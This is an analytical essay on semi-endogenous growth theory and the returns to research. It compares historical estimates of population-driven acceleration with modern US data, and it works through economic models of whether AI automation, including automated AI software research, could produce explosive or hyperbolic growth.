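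The version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model with changing workdays still explains most of England's population growth from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. The feedback from output to population therefore continued after industrialisation began. They argue that higher incomes became associated with lower fertility only in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

The formula B = λ − βs assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. A delay of one to four centuries makes little difference over ten thousand years, but it matters a great deal after 1600, when technology began to improve faster than population could respond.

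### Do the ancient and modern estimates agree?

If λ and β have been constant, the values that fit modern US data should also reproduce the acceleration in the historical record. We can test this by putting the modern β of 3.1, which assumes λ = 1, into the formula for B. We can also calculate the β implied by Roodman's B of 0.55. We calculated the results in the table ourselves from published estimates.

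| Land's share, s | B implied by β = 3.1 | β implied by B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Kremer's case with capital) | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
| 1/3 (Kremer's main case; Jones) | −0.03 | 1.35 |
| 0.54 (England before 1760; Bouscasse and colleagues) | −0.67 | 0.83 |

The comparison requires the same measure of technology in both eras. Kremer's A and the TFP behind the modern β meet this requirement because both multiply output directly. Converting only the modern figure to labour-augmenting units would raise B to 0.31 at a land share of one third, and the apparent acceleration would result only from the change of units.

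With a land share of one third, the modern β gives B = −0.03, which means almost exactly exponential growth. Population rose about 400-fold between 10,000 BC and 1900. Over that period, the population growth rate would have fallen by about a fifth with B = −0.03, but risen 27-fold with Roodman's B = 0.55. The modern β reproduces Roodman's curve only if land's share was about 0.15.

A λ below 1 does not remove the conflict, because B is positive only if r is larger than s, and lowering λ does not raise the r that fits the modern data. The baseline r of 0.32 is just below one third, but correcting for the declining ability of researchers raises it to about 0.42, which gives B = 0.2 with λ = 1. Whether modern returns would have produced any acceleration in a farming economy therefore depends on small differences between uncertain numbers.

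Ideas may have become harder to find at a faster rate, with β rising from somewhere near 1.35 to 3.1. But several other explanations fit the same mismatch:

- The research share may have risen along with population. To get B = 0.55 from β = 3.1 and a land share of one third, the share would have had to increase by 0.58% for every 1% increase in population, or about 33-fold between 10,000 BC and 1900. That is possible for societies that moved from foraging to cities with specialised craftsmen, but nobody has measured it.
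- The modern β may be too high. If technology has improved twice as fast as measured TFP, for example, β is about 1.5, close to the historical value.
- The ancient acceleration may not be real. Garfinkel's range for B before 1700, from about −0.2 to 0.5, includes −0.03.

Garfinkel's range is consistent with constant λ and β only if we reject Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. If growth was roughly exponential until 1700, a growing population cannot have caused the later acceleration by itself.

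The land share is the weakest part of the test, because the English estimate is so much higher than Kremer's. Bouscasse et al. measured how far wages fell as population grew, which is the effect the formula requires. That effect can be larger than landowners' share of income. But their estimate is for England alone, while the historical B is for the whole world. The comparison is too imprecise to show whether β changed.

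### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BC

Jones simulated the whole period instead of fitting one exponent to it. His simulation starts in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people and runs in 25-year steps. He sets land's share at one third, λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, with ideas measured in units of TFP. These values imply B = 0.58 when population adjusts immediately, which is close to Roodman's estimate.

Incomes in the model can take off only if technology improves fast enough to more than offset the crowding of a fixed amount of land. This requires r to be larger than land's share, the same condition that makes B positive. Jones's economy easily meets this condition with r = 1.5, but would narrowly fail it with the modern r of 0.32. In that case, technology and population would keep growing, but income per person would never rise permanently.

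With a constant research share, the simulation produces thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sharp rise in income, although it consistently overestimates population. Jones then adjusted the model to match population exactly by letting the share of output that goes to inventors vary over time. Workers move between jobs until wages are equal, so this share is also the share of labour that goes into finding ideas.

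In the adjusted simulation, people produced ideas about 110,000 times as fast in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Jones splits the increase into three factors that multiply together:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 |
| Earlier discoveries making research more productive | 4 |
| Greater rewards to invention | 245 |

Jones attributes the factor of 245 to better property rights and other institutions that let inventors profit from their work. Before 1900, these rewards and population contributed about equally, but rewards became much more important in the twentieth century. When Jones kept rewards at their nineteenth-century level, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later. In his model, an industrial revolution was bound to happen eventually, but not necessarily when it did.

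The factor of 245 is largely a residual. For each interval, Jones solved for the reward that made the simulated population match the actual figure at the end, without using any data on patents, prizes or inventors' incomes. If population fell or grew very slowly, he set the reward to zero and also lowered productivity. He notes that he estimated roughly as many quantities as he had data points, which leaves little to test the model against.

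The resulting history has no new ideas anywhere in the world between 500 BC and AD 600, between 1100 and 1500, or in the seventeenth century, although these periods include classical Athens, the invention of the printing press and the work of Isaac Newton. Population grew slowly in those periods partly because of plague, conquest and war, but the method treats the slow growth as an absence of invention. It also treats errors in the ancient population estimates as changes in the returns to research.

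Even with perfect population data, the model could not separate higher rewards for research from better research methods. Population determines only research productivity (θ) multiplied by the research share raised to the power λ. Jones holds θ constant and assumes that the research share was 5% in the twentieth century, so any improvement in schooling, scientific instruments or communication among inventors appears as a larger research share. The choice of 5% does not affect the factor of 245, because a different figure would rescale every earlier share by the same proportion.

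The size of the residual also depends on β. Jones preferred β = 0.5 partly because values closer to zero implied that people in 5000 BC devoted as much as 5% of output to invention, which he found implausible. He did not report a simulation with β as high as the modern estimates. We can roughly calculate what such a high β would require by keeping his path of technology and using β = 2.4, the value that fits US growth when λ is 0.75.

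Earlier discoveries would then make new ideas about 55 times harder to produce instead of 4 times easier, and the rewards factor would have to be about 57,000 instead of 245. The research share in 25,000 BC would imply less than a tenth of one full-time inventor in the whole world, compared with about 100 under Jones's own parameters. This gap is far larger than the 33-fold increase in the earlier calculation because the simulation starts 15,000 years earlier and includes the twentieth century.

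If β has always been near its modern value, something other than population must therefore have changed enormously. A rise in θ would explain the evidence as well as a change in rewards would, and so would a lower β in the past.

Income per person is a partial check on the simulation, because Jones did not choose the rewards to match it. Simulated income stays between about $270 and $400 until 1700, as the Malthusian account requires, but reaches only about $3,100 in 2000, while Maddison put world income at $5,145 in 1992. Simulated population growth peaks around 2025 instead of in the 1960s, and population levels off at more than 25 billion. The link between output and population therefore breaks about 60 years too late in the model, so the model is unreliable for estimating how much of the recent slowdown comes from that break.

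### England after 1600

If more people gradually produce more ideas, growth should not have started suddenly. Bouscasse and his co-authors looked for a sudden start in English data from 1250 to 1870. They relied mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for such a long period.

When technology doesn't change, more workers on the same land means lower wages, so wages and population move along a fixed curve. Better technology shifts the curve and lets more people earn a given wage. The Black Death of 1348 reduced England's population without changing its technology, so the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s shows the slope of the curve. By 1630, after three centuries of plague and recovery, England had returned to almost the same wage and population as in 1300. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

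Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600. How fast it was afterwards depends on what else they include in the model:

| Version | Growth per decade, 1600 to 1800 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Adding capital and the response of population to income | 3% | 16% |
| Also letting land become less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

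*When Did Growth Begin?* favors the last version. An earlier draft put the growth rates at 3% until 1760 and 6% afterward. In every version, 1600 is the most likely starting date for growth, but it is far from certain. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59%.

The English estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 does not contradict Kremer. His population figures imply that technology improved by about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the range consistent with the English data. Growth that slow would have raised productivity by only 15% in 350 years, which is hard to distinguish from zero growth.

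The change after 1600 is harder to reconcile with a smooth account. World population was about 50% larger in 1600 than in 1300. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the most favourable case for Kremer, technology growth should also have risen by 50%, from 0.4% to 0.6% per decade. The preferred English estimate is 2%, with a 95% range of 1% to 4%. England's population was no larger in 1630 than in 1300, so it cannot explain the difference.

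However, the statistical model allows average growth to change only in sudden steps, one before the Industrial Revolution and another in 1810, so gradual acceleration would also appear as a step. In the simplest version, growth does rise gradually after the break, from 3.2% per decade in 1600–1640 to 4.2% in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810.

England was also only one small part of a wider world that shared ideas, so its productivity could have started to rise because it adopted methods from elsewhere, for example through trade or skilled refugees from the continent. The English data are therefore good evidence that population size alone does not determine when a country starts to grow, but weaker evidence about the production of new ideas worldwide.

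The date rules out some explanations for the start of growth. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by making property rights secure. By the simplest estimate, English productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and growth did not speed up much after the revolution. Earlier institutional changes, such as the end of serfdom and stronger rights for farmers over their land, remain possible causes.

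The economic historian Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey emphasise culture instead. According to *When Did Growth Begin?*, they argue that growth began when people came to believe that science and rational thought could improve human life. The spread of printing and literacy may have helped. The paper finds that the timing fits reasonably well, but notes that these theories do not imply a precise date.

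In the idea production function, such a culture could raise the research share by persuading more people to experiment, or raise θ by giving them better methods. It could also lower β if systematic science made each discovery more useful for the next. However, the mismatch between ancient and modern estimates suggests that β is higher in the modern era, so the cultural explanation fits better as a change in θ or the research share.

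Part of the later acceleration came from coal replacing land as the main source of energy, rather than from a change in the returns to research. The estimated effect of land on output fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. A 1% improvement in technology can support 1.9% more people at the same income with the earlier value, and 3.4% more with the later one. Output could therefore grow much faster for a given rate of technological progress, which is why allowing for this change reduces estimated productivity growth after 1810 from 16% to 5% per decade. The steam engine was itself an invention, but it also increased how much other inventions could raise output.

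### Tests on growth since 1950

The historical comparison assumes that the semi-endogenous equation is correct. In the product-line models of Young, Peretto and others, also called *Schumpeterian* models, growth depends instead on the share of resources that goes into research. If these models had applied to a Malthusian economy with a constant research share, B would have been zero at any value of land's share, and population could not have caused any acceleration.

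*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) tested semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian growth models against US productivity data. Jones's earlier test had used the number of researchers, but this one used the growth rate of the research workforce. That rate had fallen more than threefold since 1953, both in the United States and in the five largest rich economies together. Semi-endogenous models imply that productivity growth should eventually fall in the same proportion, but it had shown no downward trend by 2000. US research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, as Schumpeterian models require for steady growth.

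Ha and Howitt also ran *cointegration* tests, which check whether two series that each drift over time keep a stable relationship. They found no such relationship between productivity and research effort, which semi-endogenous models predict, but found one between research spending and GDP, which Schumpeterian models predict. In forecasts beyond the years used to fit the models, the semi-endogenous version kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen. The Schumpeterian version forecast more accurately, though it fitted the original data only slightly better.

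How much this counts against a positive β depends on λ. Suppose technology is growing at its long-run rate of 1.9% a year when the growth of research effort drops from 6% to 2%. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology growth falls to 1.1% within 25 years. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.62, which give the same r, it falls only to 1.6%, a change that ordinary fluctuations could hide. Ha and Howitt also show that productivity growth can rise temporarily before falling if it starts below its long-run rate. Their evidence is therefore strongest against the combination of a high λ and a high β.

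Their data also end soon after TFP growth recovered in the 1990s, so the slowdown that had not appeared by 2000 may have been delayed. Growth was slower afterwards, although Bloom and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether this is temporary. The case studies of chips and crops are also evidence against the Schumpeterian models.

Later tests on other data give conflicting results. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* finds support for Schumpeterian models in a panel of rich and developing countries and in South African manufacturing, but for semi-endogenous models in the manufacturing sectors of OECD countries. It also finds that sectors differ, which makes results from pooled data less reliable.

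In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer (2020) traces some of the support for Schumpeterian models to statistical errors. One common test checks whether research spending as a share of GDP returns to a stable level after a shock. If the test includes too few past values, it can wrongly indicate stability. Other studies used only year-to-year changes, which discards information about the long-run relationship between productivity and research. After correcting for these problems, Herzer finds strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth.

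## Explosive-growth models calibrated with economy-wide returns

Hyperbolic growth ended when higher output stopped producing more people. AI could restore that feedback. If machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, an economy that doubles its output can pay for twice as many machines within a few years. Better technology also makes each machine cheaper or more capable, which further increases the effective workforce.

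Economists call an input *accumulable* if people can increase it by reinvesting output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years to labour, capital and technology all being accumulable until the demographic transition. AI that replaces workers would make labour accumulable again.

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. This differs from hyperbolic growth, since an economy on a hyperbolic path can take centuries to reach 30%, and an economy can grow by more than 30% a year without accelerating further. The models below are mostly used to study whether growth would be hyperbolic, and the returns to research matter much more in some of them than in others.

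### The share of production that cannot be multiplied

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out early formal conditions for explosive growth. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. Production and research each consist of many tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it, and from then on adding capital increases how much of that task gets done.

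Let u be the share of production that depends on inputs nobody can accumulate, which today is mainly human labour. Let f be the share of research tasks that machines do. With λ = 1 and technology measured as TFP, their condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

f · r > u

We can see why by following a 1% improvement in technology through the economy. Output rises by 1% directly. People reinvest part of the gain in machines, which brings the total rise in output to 1/u percent. Research effort then rises by f/u percent, because only the automated part of research grows with output. That eventually improves technology by another f·r/u percent. If this is more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last.

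Kremer's condition for farming societies is that r must exceed land's share of output. This is the special case where f is 1 and land is the only input that people cannot increase.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate their condition with half of all tasks automated in both production and research, and a β of 0.5. In TFP units, f·r is then 1 and u is 0.5, so growth explodes even without full automation. But the US estimate of β is 3.1, which is far less optimistic. With that estimate, f·r falls to 0.16 and growth does not explode.

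Automating all research would not produce explosive growth either. Labour receives about two thirds of income, so u is about 0.67, while r is 0.32. Growth would instead rise to a new steady rate. If population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth in income per person roughly doubles, from 0.48% to 0.94% a year. By this calculation, an economy with fully automated research could still grow more slowly in the long run than the United States has since 1950, although growth would surge during the transition.

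An explosion would also require machines to take over about half of the production work that people now do. This share falls to 37% if r is 0.42, the estimate that allows for the declining ability of researchers, and rises to 63% if r is 0.25, the estimate from the statistical fit to US productivity.

All these figures assume that extra output in one task can partly make up for a shortage in another. Aghion and colleagues find that if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, automating a larger, fixed share of research raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because the tasks people still do limit how much the automated ones can contribute.

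Continuing automation can raise the growth rate even then. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort keeps growing. If this raises the annual growth rate of effort by 4 percentage points, then with a β of 3.1 technology growth rises by 1.3 points, but it does not accelerate without limit.

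### When machines can do all the production

If machines can do every production task, u falls to zero, or to the small share of land and other natural resources. The condition then holds for almost any positive r.

Suppose machines make everything in an economy, including more machines. If they produce a third of their own value each year and people reinvest 20% of that output, the stock of machines grows by 6.7% a year, ignoring wear and tear. It keeps growing at that rate without new ideas, because twice as many machines produce twice as much. If technology doubles, the same machines produce two thirds of their value each year and the stock grows by 13.3%. Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate permanently. Diminishing returns to research determine how long the next improvement takes, but they don't lower the growth rate already reached.

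*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies this argument to Bloom and colleagues' estimates. In its model, people reinvest output in research and in capital, which includes AI workers. Growth is hyperbolic if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. This is the same condition as before, with f = 1 and the exponent equal to 1 − u. If r is 0.32, the exponent must exceed 0.68, so growth is hyperbolic even if nearly a third of production depends on fixed inputs.

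They consider 1 the natural value for the exponent because a second identical factory with identical workers and machines should double output (the *replication argument*). Their condition leaves a wide margin for error around that value.

It does not tell us how quickly growth would speed up, though. Their equations have a path on which output, capital and technology all reach infinity on the same date. With λ = 1 and no wear and tear, an economy on that path whose output is growing at the rate g has

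(1 − u + r) / ((r − u) · g)

years left. The table uses r = 0.32 and calculates the time left from two starting growth rates.

| Share of production that is fixed, u | Years left if output grows 3% a year | Years left if output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 137 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 305 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 1,510 | 151 |

Near the threshold, hyperbolic growth would look like exponential growth for centuries. The returns to research therefore strongly affect the date of an explosion, even where they hardly affect whether one occurs.

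Whether growth starts near 3% or near 30% depends mostly on how cheaply people can make AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a second model in which technology never improves, so the returns to research play no part. The economy invests in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do the work of one average American. They find that output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

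$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s here is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, for which they use a rough figure of 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices they used, that comes to about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which is in line with the historical record of Western countries, is then just enough for 30% growth. If each AI worker cost twice as much, the same saving rate would give growth of about 18%.

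This estimate relies on the comparison with the brain, but an AI system might need far more or far less computation to do the same job. The price would also rise if demand for chips exceeded supply. Still, the calculation shows that extremely fast growth requires machines that can replace workers in general and cost much less than the workers earn, but does not require high returns to research.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They say that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

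Part of their confidence comes from the historical record. They argue that semi-endogenous theory explains why growth accelerated while technology limited population, and why it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed. However, the r of 0.32 in their AI calculation produces no acceleration in a farming economy where land's share is one third. The historical evidence therefore supports the general mechanism better than it supports the model with these numbers.

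### Adding chips and software

The models discussed so far have a single kind of technology. But the AI workforce depends on computer hardware and software, which both improve much faster than TFP. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a semi-endogenous model where research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

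Their model has a technological feedback loop, in which AI improves the chips and software that AI runs on. It also has an economic one, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over in one activity. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for research on all other technology. Each field of research has its own β. α is the income share of ordinary capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

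A stripped-down version of the model shows where the terms come from. The amount of AI labour equals spending on chips, multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If spending on chips is a fixed share of output, the growth rate of AI labour is

g_AI = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant and λ = 1. If AI labour grows at rate g_AI, research effort in software grows at f_S·g_AI, and software efficiency eventually grows at 1/β_S times that rate, or f_S·g_AI/β_S. The same reasoning applies to hardware.

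Output grows for two reasons. AI labour contributes f_Y·g_AI by taking over production tasks. General research contributes f_A·g_AI/β_A through better technology, and reinvestment in ordinary capital multiplies this by 1/(1−α). Adding everything up gives g_AI multiplied by the left-hand side of the condition. When the left-hand side is above 1, a given percentage increase in AI labour leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates.

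The numbers for the condition come from the estimates already described, apart from software. For hardware, β is 0.2, based on transistors per chip. For general technology, it is 3.1, based on US TFP. For software, we can use 1, although direct estimates vary. With a labour share of 0.65, the condition is

f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.5·f_A > 1

If AI automates the same share of every activity, the coefficients add up to about 7.5, and growth explodes once that share is above 13%. The threshold is 17% if AI automates only software and hardware research, and 20% if it automates only hardware research.

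These thresholds are low, and they depend mainly on the hardware estimate. With 20% automation in every activity, a 1% increase in AI labour raises goods production by 0.2% and eventually raises software efficiency by 0.2%. General technology adds 0.1% to output. Hardware adds 1%, because the 0.2% increase in research effort eventually makes chips 1% better. The total is 1.5%, and two thirds of it comes from hardware.

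The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change in the estimates | Threshold: all activities | Software and hardware | Hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| General technology: β = 1 instead of 3.1 | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| General technology: AI research has no effect | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Software: β = 0.5 instead of 1 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Software: β = 2 instead of 1 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
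| Hardware: β = 0.14 instead of 0.2 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Hardware: β = 0.39 instead of 0.2 | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Hardware: β = 1 instead of 0.2 | 29% | 50% | 100% |

The economy-wide β, which economists have studied most, barely affects the threshold. Even removing general research from the loop raises it by only one percentage point. Bloom and colleagues' alternative measures of chip research imply hardware values from 0.14 to 0.39, and moving between these extremes doubles or nearly triples each threshold.

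Without any progress in chips or software, the condition becomes f_Y + 0.5·f_A > 1, and AI would have to automate 67% of both production and general research. Treating AI's own technologies separately lowers this threshold from 67% to 13%. Two modellers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same amount of automation if one uses economy-wide returns and the other uses the returns for chips.

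The β of 0.2 for hardware also needs a change of unit, because it describes transistors per chip and the condition requires computation per dollar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year in new AI chips, slightly slower than the growth in transistors. If the same research effort produced that improvement, β would be about 0.23 and the threshold for hardware alone about 23%, so the change of unit makes little difference here.

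In the simple model, f is the exponent on AI labour, so an automated share of 20% means that AI receives 20% of spending on the work that people used to do, not that computers can help with 20% of tasks. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and the number of transistors per chip has kept growing at about 35% a year even as chips improved enormously. If computers had already contributed a fifth of research effort in the model's sense, progress should have started to accelerate. Either their true share was smaller, or the formula exaggerates how much cheap computation can add when other parts of research remain slow.

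Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The forecast therefore depends on assumptions about the speed of automation as well as the returns to research.

They also run a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Automating 5% is enough because, with β_S = 1, full automation of software research already brings the sum in the condition to exactly 1. The 5% shares add 0.05 from production, 0.25 from hardware and 0.02 from general technology, for a total of about 1.3.

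Unlike the low thresholds in the table, this result depends heavily on software. With the 5% shares fixed, the sum stays above 1 only if β_S is below about 1.5. If β_S were 2, the sum would be 0.8, and the same automation would produce a temporary burst of growth.

A rough calculation shows how an explosion could come within a few years once software research needs no people. With β_S = 1, better software makes the next improvement harder to find but increases the AI workforce in the same proportion. These effects cancel, so the growth rate of software efficiency depends only on the amount of hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If this continued, the growth rate of software efficiency would also rise 2.3-fold a year. If software were initially improving threefold a year, it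 would be improving at a rate of 12-fold a year after one year and more than 300-fold after two.

This calculation is much simpler than the simulation and is unlikely to hold for long, but it shows that the short timescale comes mostly from the current pace of AI progress. The explosion condition alone can't determine whether an explosion would take six years or six centuries, because it doesn't include starting growth rates.

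All these calculations take the automated shares as given. The GATE model, which Ege Erdil and others at the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, makes them depend on investment. Investment in computing power and better algorithms produces more capable AI, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output can then fund more investment. GATE combines this loop with semi-endogenous growth in general technology, and it makes rapid investment costly because chip factories and data centres take time to build. Investors in the model choose how much to spend, so the pace of automation depends on how profitable it is.

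### A decade of fast-growing research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a path for AI research effort, put it into an idea production function calibrated with the economy-wide estimates, and calculate how much technology improves in ten years. Unlike the models above, theirs does not test whether growth feeds on itself.

The decade starts when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the computing power used to train models, and AI research does not set off runaway improvement in software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running AI systems doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

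They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the pair that fits US growth since the 1930s. With effort growing by 4% a year, technology normally improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. They find that TFP rises about 50-fold in the decade, which would take more than 300 years at the normal rate.

We can check this with the exact solution of the idea production function. If technology starts at A₀ and is growing at its normal rate, then after ten years

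(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (0.04/ln 5) · (5^(10λ) − 1)

With λ = 0.75, the right-hand side is about 4,340. Raising this to the power 1/2.4 gives a 33-fold increase in TFP, equal to about 280 years of normal progress. Calculating in yearly steps, with each year's final research effort applied to the whole year, gives a 49-fold increase. The published figure probably comes from a similar approximation. The conclusion still holds, because the exact solution reaches a century of progress after five and a half years.

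The result is surprisingly insensitive to β. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only how fast ideas get harder to find.

| β | Normal growth per year | Rise in TFP over the decade | Equivalent years of normal growth | Equivalent years at 1.25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4,300-fold | 280 | 670 |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 270-fold | 280 | 450 |
| 2.4 | 1.25% | 33-fold | 280 | 280 |
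| 3.1 | 0.97% | 15-fold | 280 | 220 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5-fold | 280 | 130 |

A higher β greatly reduces the improvement in technology during the AI decade, but it slows normal progress in the same proportion, so the decade still produces as much progress as 280 normal years. At 4% growth a year, research effort would take about 400 years to rise ten-million-fold. In the AI decade it rises that much in ten years, but the decade produces 280 years of progress rather than 400 because technology takes time to respond.

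The last column compares the gains in every row with the same growth rate, 1.25% a year. By this measure β does affect the result, although even a β of 5 yields more than a century of progress.

The value of λ matters more, because it determines how much of the response arrives within the decade. Using the β that fits US growth in each case, the decade produces about 310 years of normal progress if λ is 1, 175 years if it is 0.4, and only 58 years if it is 0.2. In the last case, β is 1.0 and TFP rises just 1.6-fold despite the ten-million-fold increase in effort. The meta-analysis of research effort has an average λ of 0.2, which would overturn the conclusion, although that average is probably too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect λ to be higher for AI than for people, because part of the historical penalty came from the declining ability of new researchers.

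The assumed growth of research effort matters just as much. At λ = 0.75, a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or roughly 2,700-fold in total. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the required growth at about twofold a year. They also describe a quicker route, in which effort jumps 21.5-fold at first, then grows 40% a year, or about 620-fold in total. Their conservative scenario far exceeds all of these. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, and the exact solution gives about 660 years of progress.

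None of this requires a positive sum in a feedback loop or an r above any threshold. By the end of the conservative decade, TFP is growing by about 65% a year, well above the rate that counts as explosive, but this growth is not hyperbolic. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth would begin to fall at once, and with a β of 2.4 it would fall quickly.

The weakest step is using a constant λ for a ten-million-fold increase in effort. The US data come from a 23-fold increase spread over most of a century, so they say little about what happens when so many researchers work at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine one alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers first divide up the work that is easy to do in parallel, and what remains increasingly has to happen in sequence. The growth rate of technology then rises with the logarithm of research effort:

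g_A = θ · ln(L)

They choose the units of L so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as with λ = 0.75. They also leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal rate. They acknowledge that the case for a century of technological progress in a decade no longer seems clear, particularly if ideas also get harder to find.

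The 19.6% figure is the growth rate at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, equivalent to 70 years of normal progress. The two formulas give the same effect for hiring a few more researchers today, but over the decade one gives 280 years of progress and the other 70, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

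## Returns measured inside AI research itself

If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software and the number of computer chips stayed fixed, doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would speed up if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1, and slow down if it were below 1. At 0.32, the estimate for the whole US economy, each doubling of efficiency would take almost nine times as much research as the one before, so even with twice as many researchers it would take more than four times as long.

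Total factor productivity is a poor guide to r for software, because r differs between technologies and depends on the unit of measurement. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate r directly from historical data on software. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value used for software in the calculations above with several kinds of technology.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy example in which ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research papers than the last. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is about 0.63. The first three doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months,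 and progress fades. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, r is about 1.7. The first three doublings then last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

### Software progress divided by research input

Dividing growth rates requires measures of software efficiency and research input. To measure efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at recognising images, and track how much computing power is needed to reach it. To measure research input, they usually count the people who publish in the field.

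Computer chess has an unusually detailed record. Erdil and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into gains in efficiency, and measured research input by the number of tests contributors ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but their maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

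Simple division overestimates r here because efficiency growth had not settled at its long-run rate. With an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast as that. With a λ of 0.39, growth takes many years to fall to the long-run rate. Some of the growth also came from a single jump in 2020, when developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

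The chess estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it does not establish whether r is above or below that threshold. It also measures returns to tests, not to researchers.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of four other fields, so they used the Bayesian method with its deliberately vague prior. We calculated the growth in the number of authors from their other figures.

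| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | r by simple division | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

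In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and efficiency here means how few trials it needs. SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution under constraints.

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a far higher r, because few new researchers joined the field. Their efficiency figure is the least direct, because it combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's finding that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware.

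The vision estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, but it depends heavily on which data are used. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. With the same growth in the number of authors, r would be about 0.8.
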